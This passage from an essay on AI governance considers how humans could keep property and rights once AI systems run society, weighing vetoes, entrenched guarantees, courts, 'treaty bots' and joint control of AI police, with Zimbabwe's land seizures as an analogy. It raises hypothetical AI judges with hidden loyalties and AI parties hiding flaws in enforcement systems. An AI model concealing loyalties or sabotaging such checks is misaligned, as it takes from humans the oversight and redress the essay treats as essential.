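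The humans would also have to be able to use their veto. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right to stop an AI system but lose the practical ability if it has no workable alternative. If AI systems ran the hospitals, ports and electricity grid, a chamber would hesitate to refuse a taking when refusal could bring those services to a halt. Backup systems and people who still knew how to run the services would make its veto more credible, but they would cost money even in years when nobody needed them.

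**Property rights that no majority can remove** would be a substitute for accountability. Owners wouldn't need to win an election or persuade anybody, which would appeal to people who expect to lose every vote. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that if society ran on digital time, and wars, revolutions and confiscations stayed as frequent relative to its pace, a single human lifetime would contain far too many of them. For example, a society that confiscated property once a century would do so about once a year if it moved a hundred times faster. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people would need extremely stable protections, and suggest that humanity might control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10 per cent.

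A fixed limit also protects whatever people owned when it was written. In Zimbabwe, that meant land that settlers had taken by force, and many Zimbabweans understandably saw the guarantee as an injustice. AIs might one day say the same about a rule that kept a tenth of everything for humans. A rule that protected only existing property would not help humans who own none, such as tenants, or stop owners from losing their land by sale. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to outbid humans for land and energy if they can use them more productively, and an owner who can't afford food will sell without a court order.

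Zimbabwe's parliament began to weaken the country's guarantee in 1990, when its ten years of special protection ended. From 2000 the government seized most of the white-owned farms, usually without paying for the land. A limit on majorities therefore needs someone outside the majority to enforce it.

**Courts that humans can trust** come closest to meeting the requirement in step 2. They would hear a single owner's case, require the taker to give reasons and be able to order it to return the land. They could also make the other safeguards effective by deciding whether a taking falls under the veto or the guarantee. But it is hard to say who should judge. Human judges might not be able to follow evidence that an AI government prepared, and AI judges might have loyalties that humans couldn't detect.

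Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties who distrust each other would build to enforce an agreement. If the two built one together, the less capable party might miss a flaw the other had hidden in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable party could design the system and the more capable one inspect it. Under that arrangement, humans would write the judge and the AIs would check it. This fails if humans can't build a good enough judge without help, which may be true by the time they need one.

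Bostrom and Shulman also consider creating a large majority of AIs that want to uphold human rights and would design their successors to want the same. Humans could then be safe even if heavily outnumbered. But because this commitment would be fixed in the voters' minds, they could never decide that the humans were wrong, however good their reasons, so it is doubtful that they would really have a say of their own. Bostrom and Shulman concede that engineering minds to consent may be objectionable. Barnett might find these voters uncomfortably similar to the engineered children.

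Even a good judge's ruling can go unenforced, as the one for the Cherokee did. Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled against the farm seizures in 2000, but they continued, and the chief justice left office early after threats from the government's supporters. In 2008 a regional tribunal ruled for a group of farmers, but Zimbabwe refused to comply and the region's leaders suspended the tribunal. In a mixed community, the police and the army would probably consist largely of AI systems, so Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to control them jointly. Humans would need to be one of those groups.
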